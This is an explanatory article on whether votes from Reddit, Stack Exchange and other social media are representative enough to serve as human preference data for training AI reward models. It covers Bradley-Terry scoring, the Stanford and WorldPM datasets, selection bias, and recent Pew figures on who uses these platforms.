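# Social media users as a source of human preference data for AI alignment: representativeness and bias

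## How votes, likes and posts become training data

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of the practical work today concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but the text contains both good and bad answers, and the training rewards the model for predicting either. Developers therefore train the model further on evidence of what people prefer. Usually they pay people to compare answers. Some researchers instead use the votes, likes and judgments that social media users give each other's posts, although the users did not set out to supply such evidence. This practice rests on the assumption that these users approve of roughly the same things as people in general.

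Developers train models on people's comparisons of answers because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. People do not always agree on which answers are good, though. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in the early Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but granted that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective and that people in different cultures count different things as harm. The comparisons therefore depend partly on who makes them.

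### From a choice to a score

*Preference data* are records of which of two or more responses people preferred. They usually consist of *preference pairs*, each made up of one prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The mark is only relative, so when both responses are wrong, the preferred one is the less wrong of the two.

A single pair covers a single prompt. To get a judgment on answers that nobody has compared, developers train a *reward model* on many thousands of pairs. This is typically a language model with one small layer added on top, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the response's score. The standard way of tying scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have the scores a and b,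 the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) about 1.22, so the predicted chance that someone picks A is 3.32 / 4.54, or 73%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 73%, because only the gap between them matters. The training penalty, as Lambert derives it, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty across all pairs.

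The same arithmetic applies when people disagree. If 100 people judge this pair, and 73 prefer A and 27 prefer B, the total penalty is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The 27 people who prefer B keep that gap from being larger, but each answer has only one score, so A ranks higher for everyone, including them.

The model that the public will use then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, to keep it from producing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on.

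### Text, votes and verdicts

Social media material becomes training data in three forms: text, votes that researchers convert into preference pairs, and moral verdicts that they convert into labels. The best-documented examples of all three come from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, each with its own members, rules and moderators.

When developers use posts as text, they treat them as samples of human writing and ignore who upvoted what. Reddit appeals to them because its posts cover a wide range of subjects. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Reddit ma dość podbierania treści. Ucierpimy na tym* (2026), describes billions of contributions on nearly everything, from car repairs to health problems.

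Social media posts can also supply text for other people to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, began with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The researchers kept only posts from subreddits that the general population could follow, with summaries of roughly equal length, which left 123,169 posts. They then hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, showed them pairs of summaries of the same post, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to train the summariser. People preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate the Reddit summaries.

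Stiennon and colleagues collected human preferences over summaries of Reddit posts, but Reddit upvotes played no part. The preferences came from labellers, who were trained to follow the researchers' idea of a good summary. The researchers defined the task as producing summaries that were good "according to our judgments". In an earlier project, the labellers had liked summaries that the researchers did not, so this time the team trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers. The labellers agreed with the researchers in 77% of the comparisons tested, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). "Human preferences over Reddit posts" would describe the project accurately, but a reader could easily take it to mean the preferences of Reddit's users.

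In Anthropic's 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues used Reddit votes to create training data. For each post in an archive, they sampled two chains of comments that were identical except for the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. This gave them 1.1 million training pairs from about fifty subreddits that they believed had the highest data quality, including r/personalfinance, r/relationship_advice, r/philosophy and r/malefashionadvice. They added 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where they treated an article after the removal of vandalism as better than the article before it.

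Askell and colleagues trained their reward model first on public data, including the votes, and then on a smaller, more specific set of human preferences. The first stage helped the model learn more from few examples in the second. The benefit transferred poorly when they trained only on which comment had won, and they suspected that the model was picking up trivial features such as length. It transferred well once they also trained the model to imitate the winning comment. Their description of the Reddit pairs sets no condition on when the two comments were posted, an omission that the Stanford researchers discussed below set out to avoid.

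On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. The resulting verdict labels a person's conduct, with no second response for comparison. Askell and colleagues left this subreddit out of their vote data because it overlapped with a set of moral judgments they used later in training.

### Building one pair

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is a public collection of preference pairs made entirely from Reddit votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford assembled 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits for training reward models. Each pair consists of a post asking a question and two comments that answer it directly. People wrote both comments, and the preference between them comes from everyone who voted. Anthropic had earlier published a dataset of 91,000 pairs in which single annotators chose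 between machine-written replies.

One post in the dataset, from the cooking forum r/AskCulinary, is by someone who has ten pounds of raspberries and has been using tweezers to take them apart down to the seeds. One reply suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down the fruit's tissue. The example below assumes that this reply was the last of three, and uses invented arrival times and final scores. A comment's score here is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

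- Reply X, posted at 12:05, has a score of 6.
- Reply Y, posted at 12:40, has a score of 4.
- Reply Z, the Pectinex suggestion, posted at 14:10, has a score of 9.

Three replies make three possible pairs. A pair is kept only if the later reply has the higher score, and that reply is marked as preferred.

| Pair | Later comment | Higher score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y | X | discarded |
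| X and Z | Z | Z | kept, Z preferred |
| Y and Z | Z | Z | kept, Z preferred |

The reason for the rule is exposure. An early comment is on the page for longer, more people see it, and it tends to collect more votes whatever its quality. X's lead over Y may therefore mean only that X arrived 35 minutes sooner. Z had less time than either and still overtook both, which the researchers take as a sign that readers thought it more helpful. (Their numbered list of criteria words the time condition the other way round. Their explanation of the method, and their definition of the field that records the gap in seconds, both give the rule as stated here.)

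The rule removes only one explanation for a high score. A late comment may have benefited from a burst of traffic, and because scores are public, early votes can influence later ones. The rule also means that the first comment under a post can never be preferred in any pair, however good it is, because no comment came before it, and that the last comment can never be rejected. If late comments tend to differ in wording from early ones, for instance by being longer or by correcting what others wrote, a reward model can learn to score that difference even if its training data has no timestamps.

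The pairs also contain fewer independent judgments than their number suggests, because the same score can be used in several pairs. Z's nine points count in two pairs here, and a post with fifty comments, the most that the researchers collected from any one post, could produce 1,225 pairs. The researchers advise limiting the number of pairs per post when training on the data. They also suggest using only pairs in which one score is at least about twice the other, because a narrow lead is a weak signal. That rule would keep the pair of Y and Z (4 against 9) and drop the pair of X and Z (6 against 9).

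A good deal of Reddit never reaches the dataset. The researchers admitted a subreddit only if it had at least 100,000 subscribers, if its posts asked for something, if its members valued answers for their helpfulness, and if those answers had some objective footing. By this last test r/askscience qualifies and r/AskAmericans does not. Within each subreddit they started from the thousand highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find similar ones. They then dropped:

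- posts that were edited, marked as adult content, made in 2023 or later, or that consisted of a link to another page;
- posts by moderators or by users who had since deleted their accounts;
- comments by moderators, by deleted users, or by the person who had asked the question;
- posts with a score below 10 and comments with a score below 2.

The threshold of 2 excludes comments that other members voted down or ignored, even as the losing half of a pair. The absence of rejected comments from the data is partly why the researchers advise against using it to teach a model to avoid harm.

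The researchers write that Reddit users on these subreddits are "not representative of the broader population". They cite the Pew Research Center for the finding that Reddit's users as a whole are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. They note that no such figures exist for individual subreddits, so the 385,563 pairs come with no information on who voted in each one. They add that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no source, and that people might have voted differently if they couldn't see the current score.

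The researchers trained a model on all 18 subreddits, and it picked the comment with the higher score 72% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the forum. They also warn that a model trained on one forum will do badly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on cooking and tested on cars. Differences in vocabulary and subject matter surely explain part of this, but it still suggests caution about treating the votes of 18 forums as samples of one general human taste.

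### Who can get the data in 2026

The Stanford team collected its data under the terms of Reddit's programming interface (API), without a separate agreement with the company. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit now blocks most automated crawlers and requires AI companies to buy licences, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic had kept scraping the site after claiming to have stopped. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-collection firms on similar grounds. Reddit also plans to put most of the site behind a login. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in October 2026 that tests would begin before the end of the year in countries outside the United States, and said that the great majority of unauthorised scraping goes through pages that anyone can open without an account.

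Google and OpenAI have publicly known licences to Reddit's data. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Google was paying $60 million a year for access to Reddit's API. Fortune also reported that OpenAI signed an agreement in May 2024 to display Reddit's content and train on it, for an undisclosed sum. Both licences were still in place in the summer of 2026, but Google's was close to expiry. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described a debate among Reddit's executives over whether to renew it, because Google's AI answers may keep people from clicking through to Reddit. Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. The revenue line that includes it came to $48 million of the company's $895 million total in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

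Other AI developers own social media platforms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought the social network X in March 2025, and X's terms of service already allowed AI training on users' posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union.

These arrangements are public for text, but it is unclear what the companies do with votes and likes. Public descriptions of the Reddit licences refer to content and discussions, and don't specify whether Google or OpenAI converts scores into preference pairs. They probably could, since the Stanford researchers got scores and timestamps from Reddit before the restrictions and Google reportedly pays for access to the API, but that isn't evidence that they do. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular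 language models, and that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its human preference data in full together with the methods used to collect it. The direct evidence on vote-trained models therefore comes from research datasets such as Stanford's, whose newest posts date from 2022, and from papers such as Anthropic's. Any claim that a current commercial chatbot was trained on Reddit users' votes, rather than just their text, is a guess.

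### Representative of whom, and about what

A dataset is *representative* if the opinions in it match those of the people it is supposed to stand for. This definition is incomplete without a *target population*, such as the users of a particular product, the adults of one country, or everyone the model's answers will affect. It also requires specifying which opinions are at issue. Bakers on Reddit may represent bakers everywhere very well on why a sponge cake collapsed, but poorly on whether a wedding guest may bring an uninvited child.

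The Stanford researchers chose forums whose questions have some objective basis, and much of their data fits that aim. A quarter of the pairs come from two subreddits, on cooking and baking. But 41,646 pairs, more than a tenth, come from r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, and the dataset also includes forums for legal advice, workplace disputes and philosophy. A reward model trained on the whole set scores answers from all these forums on the same scale, whether people were voting on how to seed a raspberry or on arguments about a contested moral question.

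*Selection bias* is the error that arises because the people in the data differ from the target population in the opinions being measured. Suppose that half of a country's adults are under 45, and that 70% of them prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 40% of older adults. Across the country, 55% of adults prefer A. Now suppose that 70% of a platform's voters are under 45. If the platform's voters have the same preferences as other people in their age group, 61% of them prefer A, so the selection bias is six percentage points. A reward model fitted to one independent choice from each voter would score A 0.45 above B, more than double the 0.20 gap that the whole country's choices would give.

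If younger and older people agreed about A and B, the same lopsided membership would not bias the result on this question. So a finding that a platform's users are mostly young, or mostly male, does not by itself show that their preferences are misleading. Preferences can also mislead when the age mix is right. Suppose the platform attracts the two age groups in equal numbers, but the people who join and vote favour A more than others their age do, with 80% of the younger members and 60% of the older ones preferring it. Then 70% of its voters prefer A, which is fifteen points too high, and checking the members' ages would not reveal the error.

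## The case for forum data and the case against it

Researchers who use votes know that errors like these can occur, but every method of finding out what people prefer has its own problems, and votes avoid several that other methods have.

One problem with hiring annotators is the cost. Stiennon and colleagues hired, trained and supervised annotators to get 64,832 comparisons. Users of Reddit and Stack Exchange had already voted many millions of times for their own reasons, so a researcher needs only a copy of the records and a rule for pairing the answers.

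Annotators also know who is paying them. The OpenAI researchers trained theirs to share a particular idea of a good summary, so the preferences in the data partly reflect the researchers' own. Forum users who upvote a reply aren't trying to please a researcher, and usually don't know that one might study their votes.

Voters tend to know something about the subject, too. An annotator gets whichever question comes next in the queue, while the people on a forum about bread are mostly there because they bake. A few dozen contractors could not include an expert on every subject covered by Reddit's many thousands of subreddits. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for a public collection of web text, Reddit provides "decentralized curation by design". But people choose which forums to join, and the same choice that makes voters knowledgeable also makes them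 unrepresentative, since people who don't bake mostly stay away from a forum about bread.

### Votes as a first stage of training

Askell and colleagues introduced *preference model pretraining*, which trains a reward model on votes before training it on more expensive data. They expected good human comparisons to be expensive and wanted to know how much cheap public data could reduce the need for them. Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of their mixture. They scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to a whole number, and adding one if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. If none of the answers was accepted, answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair, while an answer with 15 upvotes scores 4 and ranks above both.

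After this first stage they trained the models on seven other tasks. One used OpenAI's summary comparisons, one asked for the sensible ending to a short passage, and five consisted of ethical judgments. With only 500 pairs per task, the first stage on votes clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs the gain shrank, so votes were most useful as a substitute for expensive data when that data was scarce.

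Askell and colleagues also found that discarding some of the voters' information helped. They split each pair into two lessons, that A is good and that B is bad, instead of teaching the model that A beats B. This raised accuracy on the later tasks by about five points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. They suspected that a ranking learned from votes may clash with the ranking the model needs later, so that the model has to unlearn it. To test this, they built a toy problem from 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, arranged in an arbitrary order. They trained some models first on scrambled versions of that order and then taught every model the true one. The more scrambled the first order, the more slowly a model learned the true one, and past a certain point it did worse than a model that had skipped the first stage.

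This supports a limited use of votes. Something learned from the votes carried over to tasks that had little resemblance to a forum, which is evidence in their favour. But a rough sense of good and bad carried over best, and the finer order in which forum members ranked their answers partly interfered. A later stage of training also had the final influence on the model. Askell and colleagues noted that "the choice of who provides feedback data to train models has broad implications".

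### Fifteen million pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, made a much bolder claim for votes in *WorldPM*. They wanted to know whether reward models keep improving as developers add votes and enlarge the model, the way language models improve with more text. Their target was a single representation of human preferences, which they called "world preference".

They began by comparing forums. From each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora they collected 800,000 pairs, made by sampling two replies to the same post with different net votes. They trained the same model, with 7 billion parameters, on each set and tested the results on five benchmarks:

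- PPE-Human consists of choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots.
- PPE-Objective pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.
- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and relies mainly on the language model GPT-4 for its labels, with human checks.
- RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, reasoning or code, and safety, and include answers with planted errors.

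The figures are percentages of pairs in which the model picked the preferred answer. Guessing would give 50.

| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics forum only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, an existing open reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
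| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The Stack Exchange score of 62.8 on human choices is better than it looks, because people disagree and no model gets near 100. Even the best model in the study, which was ten times larger and also trained on conventional preference data, reached only about 68. Training on Stack Exchange votes closed roughly 70% of the gap between guessing and that score, compared with 28% for Reddit votes.

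Reddit covers the widest range of ordinary life, but its votes were the worst predictor of what Chatbot Arena's visitors chose, which counts against the argument from breadth. The result isn't a fair test of Reddit at its best, though. Wang and colleagues don't describe a time rule like the Stanford researchers', so some replies may have won only because they were early. Moderation may also matter, since Wang and colleagues credit Stack Exchange's strict quality control for the reliability of its votes.

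The researchers first assumed that forum votes were noisy, and tried to clean them by dropping every pair that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score for Quora from 69.0 to 85.4 but helped Stack Exchange only a little. They then trained a model on the rejected pairs alone. It picked the answer that Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred only 37% to 38% of the time, so it had learned roughly the opposite of their preferences. The researchers concluded that the rejected votes were genuine but opposing human preferences, and that filtering would only train the new reward model to reproduce the old one's preferences.

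The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first half doesn't follow. If the voters had decided every pair by tossing a coin, half their votes would contradict the old reward model, and a model trained on that half would learn to reverse the old model's rankings, just as this one did. The experiment therefore can't show whether the voters' disagreement with the old model was real or random.

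The team dropped Reddit and Quora for the main run, reasoning that Stack Exchange had the best data and that a model trained on it was also best at predicting votes elsewhere. They gathered about 15 million pairs and trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured each model by its average loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, on unseen pairs. The results depended on the kind of test.

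On pairs where the worse answer reads well but contains an error or misses the question, the penalty fell steadily at every model size as votes accumulated. On mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, where there is one right answer, the smallest model learned nothing useful, the middle one improved on some tests, and the largest improved on all of them. On subjective tests, where the label is someone's opinion, the penalty soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. This happened with Chatbot Arena visitors' choices, trained annotators' ratings, and GPT-4's judgments.

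Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Some judges like long answers with headings and bold type, and the researchers' models relied less on length as they trained on more votes. When the researchers controlled for length and formatting, the largest model overtook the middle one on most of the subjective tests. Extra votes still brought no improvement, which they call an open question.

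They also show cases where the human judge was plainly wrong. One question asked whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't have to, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The Chatbot Arena visitor preferred the answer with a false proof. The vote-trained model scored the correct answer 2.6 higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 93% confidence in that answer. Cases like this count in favour of the votes, but they can't explain the flat results on questions that have no correct answer.

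Votes were useful as preparation for training on conventional preference data. Starting from the vote-trained 72-billion-parameter model and then training on about 7,000 conventional preference pairs raised accuracy on a programming test from 70% to 77%, and on human choices from 62% to 66%. With 800,000 conventional pairs, the gains were about one point on each. Askell and colleagues had found the same pattern four years earlier at a smaller scale.

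### Does this amount to world preference?

The phrase is broader than the experiments can support. The final model was trained only on Stack Exchange, a family of websites where most questions concern programming or mathematics. Wang and colleagues call Stack Exchange "representative" in the sense that a model trained on it predicts results on other forums and benchmarks. They did not compare its voters with any population.

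Their best argument for generality is that votes from the mathematics forum alone produced a model about as good at predicting general preferences as votes from the whole of Stack Exchange. They infer that human preferences do not depend on the domain. Their more careful claim, that "users within the same forum community demonstrate consistent preference patterns", is closer to what they tested, because they varied the topic but kept roughly the same kind of voter. They did not vary the voters' country, age or politics, and they acknowledge that they did not control for cultural tendencies.

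A simpler explanation fits all the results. People who vote on technical answers reward care, relevance and correctness, which make an answer better on almost any subject. A model that learns these qualities will improve on tests with right answers but stop improving where reasonable people want different things. If so, votes from Stack Exchange are good evidence about competence but weak evidence about values, and the word "world" is accurate only for competence.

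### Who drops out before the data reach a model

The first objection to forum data is that many people are missing from it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection to web text in general, as developers were rapidly enlarging their training sets. It argued that a large dataset does not necessarily contain diverse viewpoints, because people drop out at every stage between having an opinion and appearing in the data.

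Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, so they write more of the web. Some sites carry extra weight, and their members are an even narrower group. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and surveys of Wikipedia's contributors in which 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. The Reddit figures are ten years old, and the next section gives current ones.

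Some of those who join then leave or say less. Bender and colleagues draw on ethnographic research on Twitter, now X, which documented users who lost their accounts after receiving death threats, while the people who threatened them kept theirs. Harassment affected many groups, including disabled people, immigrants and victims of domestic abuse. As harassed users withdraw, the site suits the remaining members better and becomes less inviting to those who left.

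People who leave may move to other sites, but web crawlers, which collect pages by following links, are less likely to find them there. Some older adults, for example, prefer to discuss sensitive subjects on blogs rather than the big platforms, and have blogged at length about age discrimination. Few other pages link to these blogs, so little of that discussion reaches a training set.

Developers then filter what they have collected, and some use votes to do so. For GPT-2, an early model in the line that led to ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted pages that people had found worthwhile. According to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it used only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, which it treated as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny". A new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so two approving readers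 were enough. According to OpenWebText2's account, the collection ran up to December 2017 and excluded non-English pages.

The same votes also shaped the next model. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the pages in a huge web archive that most resembled GPT-2's collection, so even pages no Reddit user had seen were selected by their resemblance to pages Reddit users had approved. Bender and colleagues grant that the filter removed a lot of gibberish, but object that nobody measured what else it removed. They make a similar point about another large text collection, which excluded any page containing one of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. That rule removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves.

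Bender and colleagues argue that the resulting text overrepresents the dominant view, and that its size lets developers present it as the view of humanity. They add that the text preserves the attitudes of the time it was written, while social movements keep changing what people find acceptable. Preference data have the same weakness, so a reward model trained today on the Stanford pairs would learn what forum members approved of in 2022 or earlier.

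The argument is convincing about who is absent, and it applies more strongly to votes than to text, because many people read a forum without voting. It is less informative about how far the missing opinions differ from the recorded ones. Bender and colleagues claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the text than in the population, but their evidence in this part of the paper concerns membership, moderation and filtering. They do not compare the views in a training set with a survey of the public.

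### Which cultures the models resembled

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison using finished models instead of training sets. They used data on 94,278 people in 65 nations from the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, family, trust, politics and similar matters, mostly through interviews at home. They put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT, drew 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the human answers on 262 variables.

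GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For 49 of the nations, the researchers had a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. The greater that distance, the less GPT's answers resembled the nation's, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

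Atari and colleagues found the same lean in GPT when they tested how it groups things. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, and others pair hair with shampoo because people use them together. Pairing by category is more common in societies that psychologists call WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Their explanation, which they call "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", is that GPT's training data leans the same way.

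A country's average hides minority views. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), which also uses the World Values Survey, notes that the survey captures only each country's mainstream views. The explanation Atari and colleagues give is also less certain than their finding. They call the training data the most likely cause, but they did not vary it. OpenAI's annotators and instructions had also shaped GPT's answers, and the study cannot separate their influence from that of the text. GPT resembled a country's people more closely where more of them were online (a correlation of 0.69), as the argument from access predicts, but the correlations with national income and human development were stronger (0.85 for each). These measures tend to rise and fall together across countries, so the correlations can't show whether internet access explains the resemblance.

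The models are from 2023, and the study didn't examine votes. It still supports the case against forum data, because if a language model already leans towards one group of countries, training it further on votes from people in those countries does not counteract that lean.

### Paid annotators as the alternative

Defenders of votes can fairly reply that the usual alternative is a small group of contractors. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 people through a freelancing site and the data company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, reports that 53% of the group were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States. They were split about evenly between men and women, three quarters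 were under 35, and 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators, who also worked for OpenAI, varied in nationality and age but were more likely to be white and American. The demographic data for both projects come from voluntary surveys.

The selection went beyond age and education. Ouyang and colleagues chose people who did well on a screening test, and *Decoding Alignment* reports that the test mainly measured agreement with the developers about which material was sensitive and which answers were better. Forum members at least choose themselves, whereas these developers chose people partly for sharing their opinions. This is selection bias by design, although the developers had the reasonable aim of getting careful and consistent work. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who produced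 none of it agreed 77% of the time. These figures show that the work was consistent, but not whether a wider public would have made the same choices.

A small pool can also misrepresent the population by chance. In the earlier example, 55% of a country's adults preferred answer A, but votes on a platform with too many young voters gave a figure of 61%. If a developer instead asked 40 adults drawn at random, the standard error would be √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or about 8 points, and in roughly one draw out of five fewer than half of the 40 would prefer A. The platform's 6-point error is comparable or smaller. A platform whose voters are fifteen points off, as in the other example, does worse than nearly all such draws. So votes can be more accurate than a small pool, but only when the skew is modest, and the developer needs outside evidence to know whether it is.

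Critics of forum data can accept all these facts about annotators, since Reddit's voters are no more representative just because contractors are unrepresentative too. A developer can also make a pool of annotators more representative by asking them who they are, noticing that nobody over 60 took part, and hiring some people over 60. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that groups a model will affect should be among its annotators. Nobody can check for missing groups this way in the Stanford pairs, which come with no information about the voters.

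In practice, developers rarely use that chance in public. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later models. Developers can also collect feedback from the people who use their products, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that this made OpenAI's feedback much more diverse, since users in 193 countries could give it. But these users choose themselves, as forum members do, and the number of countries doesn't show how many people from each took part. For the chatbots now on sale, an outsider can't tell whether the annotators were closer to the public than Reddit's voters are, so the case for annotators rests on what developers could do with them.

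### Where the two sides part

Most of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can investigate, such as who the users are and especially how much their opinions differ from other people's. The difference may depend on the subject, and could be small for tax advice but large for questions about marriage or policing.

The defenders also assume that an upvote records a judgment that one answer is better than another. But voters don't have to read both answers, and they may upvote a joke or a reply that already has many votes. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on pairs whose scores differed by only one or two votes did about as well on most tests as one trained on pairs that differed by eleven or more. They take this as evidence that narrow wins are informative, but it could equally mean that the extra votes behind a wide win add little information about quality.

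Even if the voters are unusual and their votes record real preferences, the skew might not reach the finished model. Developers who train on votes first train on other data afterwards, and a reward model may learn mostly the general signs of a careful answer. Atari and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this because it covers only models that have finished training. Settling it would require a test that changes whose votes a model learns from and keeps everything else the same.

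Finally, it is unclear whether anyone can repair the data. Developers could weight the votes of under-represented groups more heavily, but they would need to know who cast them, and people who never joined a forum have left no votes to weight. Bender and colleagues would rather choose which communities to include and document the choice, even if the resulting dataset is much smaller. Both approaches assume that a model ought to reflect what the public prefers, which some critics of preference data deny.

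## Who uses the platforms and how their opinions compare with the public's

Bender and colleagues described Reddit's users as young and mostly male, citing figures from 2016, when the site was still small. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* found that year that 4% of US adults used Reddit. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) puts the share at 18% in 2021 and 26% in 2025. Pew stopped relying on phone interviews between 2021 and 2025, so Gottfried and Park are cautious about comparing results across the change, but the rise from 4% to 26% is far too large to be a product of the method.

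### Reddit and X in the United States

The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's 2026 fact sheet on social media. Pew surveyed 5,511 adults online, on paper or by phone between the end of January and the middle of June. A quarter said they ever use Reddit, and 18% said they ever use X. The table shows the percentage of each group that uses each site.

| Group | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
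| All adults | 25 | 18 |
| Aged 18–29 | 40 | 31 |
| Aged 30–49 | 35 | 20 |
| Aged 50–64 | 18 | 17 |
| Aged 65 and over | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 27 | 23 |
| Women | 23 | 14 |
| White | 25 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 19 | 20 |
| Black | 26 | 25 |
| Asian | 43 | 27 |
| High school or less | 12 | 14 |
| Some college | 27 | 20 |
| College graduates | 36 | 22 |
| Income under $30,000 | 16 | 14 |
| $30,000–$69,999 | 20 | 17 |
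| $70,000–$99,999 | 27 | 15 |
| $100,000 and over | 36 | 24 |
| Urban | 27 | 21 |
| Suburban | 29 | 19 |
| Rural | 16 | 14 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20 | 20 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32 | 19 |

The gap between men and women on Reddit has nearly closed. Pew Research Center (2013) found men twice as likely as women to use the site. The gap is now four percentage points, though sampling error means it could be anywhere from about one to seven. Differences by age, education and party are much larger. Adults under 30 are nearly seven times as likely to use Reddit as those over 65, and college graduates are three times as likely as people with only a high school education. The share of Democrats who use it is 12 points higher than the share of Republicans. X has a smaller education gap than Reddit and almost no party gap, but a wider gap between men and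 women.

These figures include anyone who "ever" uses a site, even someone who reads one Reddit thread a month and never votes on posts or comments.

### From usage rates to shares of users

The table shows how likely a man is to use Reddit. For a dataset made from Reddit, the useful number is the reverse, how likely a Reddit user is to be a man. To get from one to the other, multiply each group's usage rate by the group's share of the population, then divide by the usage rate of everybody:

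share of users who are men = (men's share of adults × men's usage rate) / usage rate of all adults

Men are about 49% of American adults, and 27% of men and 23% of women use Reddit. Out of every 100 adults, then, 0.49 × 27 = 13.2 are men who use Reddit and 0.51 × 23 = 11.7 are women who do. The total, 25, matches Pew's, and men are 13.2 / 25, or 53%, of Reddit's users. The same calculation gives a men's share of 61% for X.

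In 2016, 4% of adults used Reddit and 67% of those users were men, so about 5.5% of men and 2.6% of women used it. Over the next ten years, men's usage rate grew about fivefold and women's about ninefold, which brought a site that was two thirds male close to an even split.

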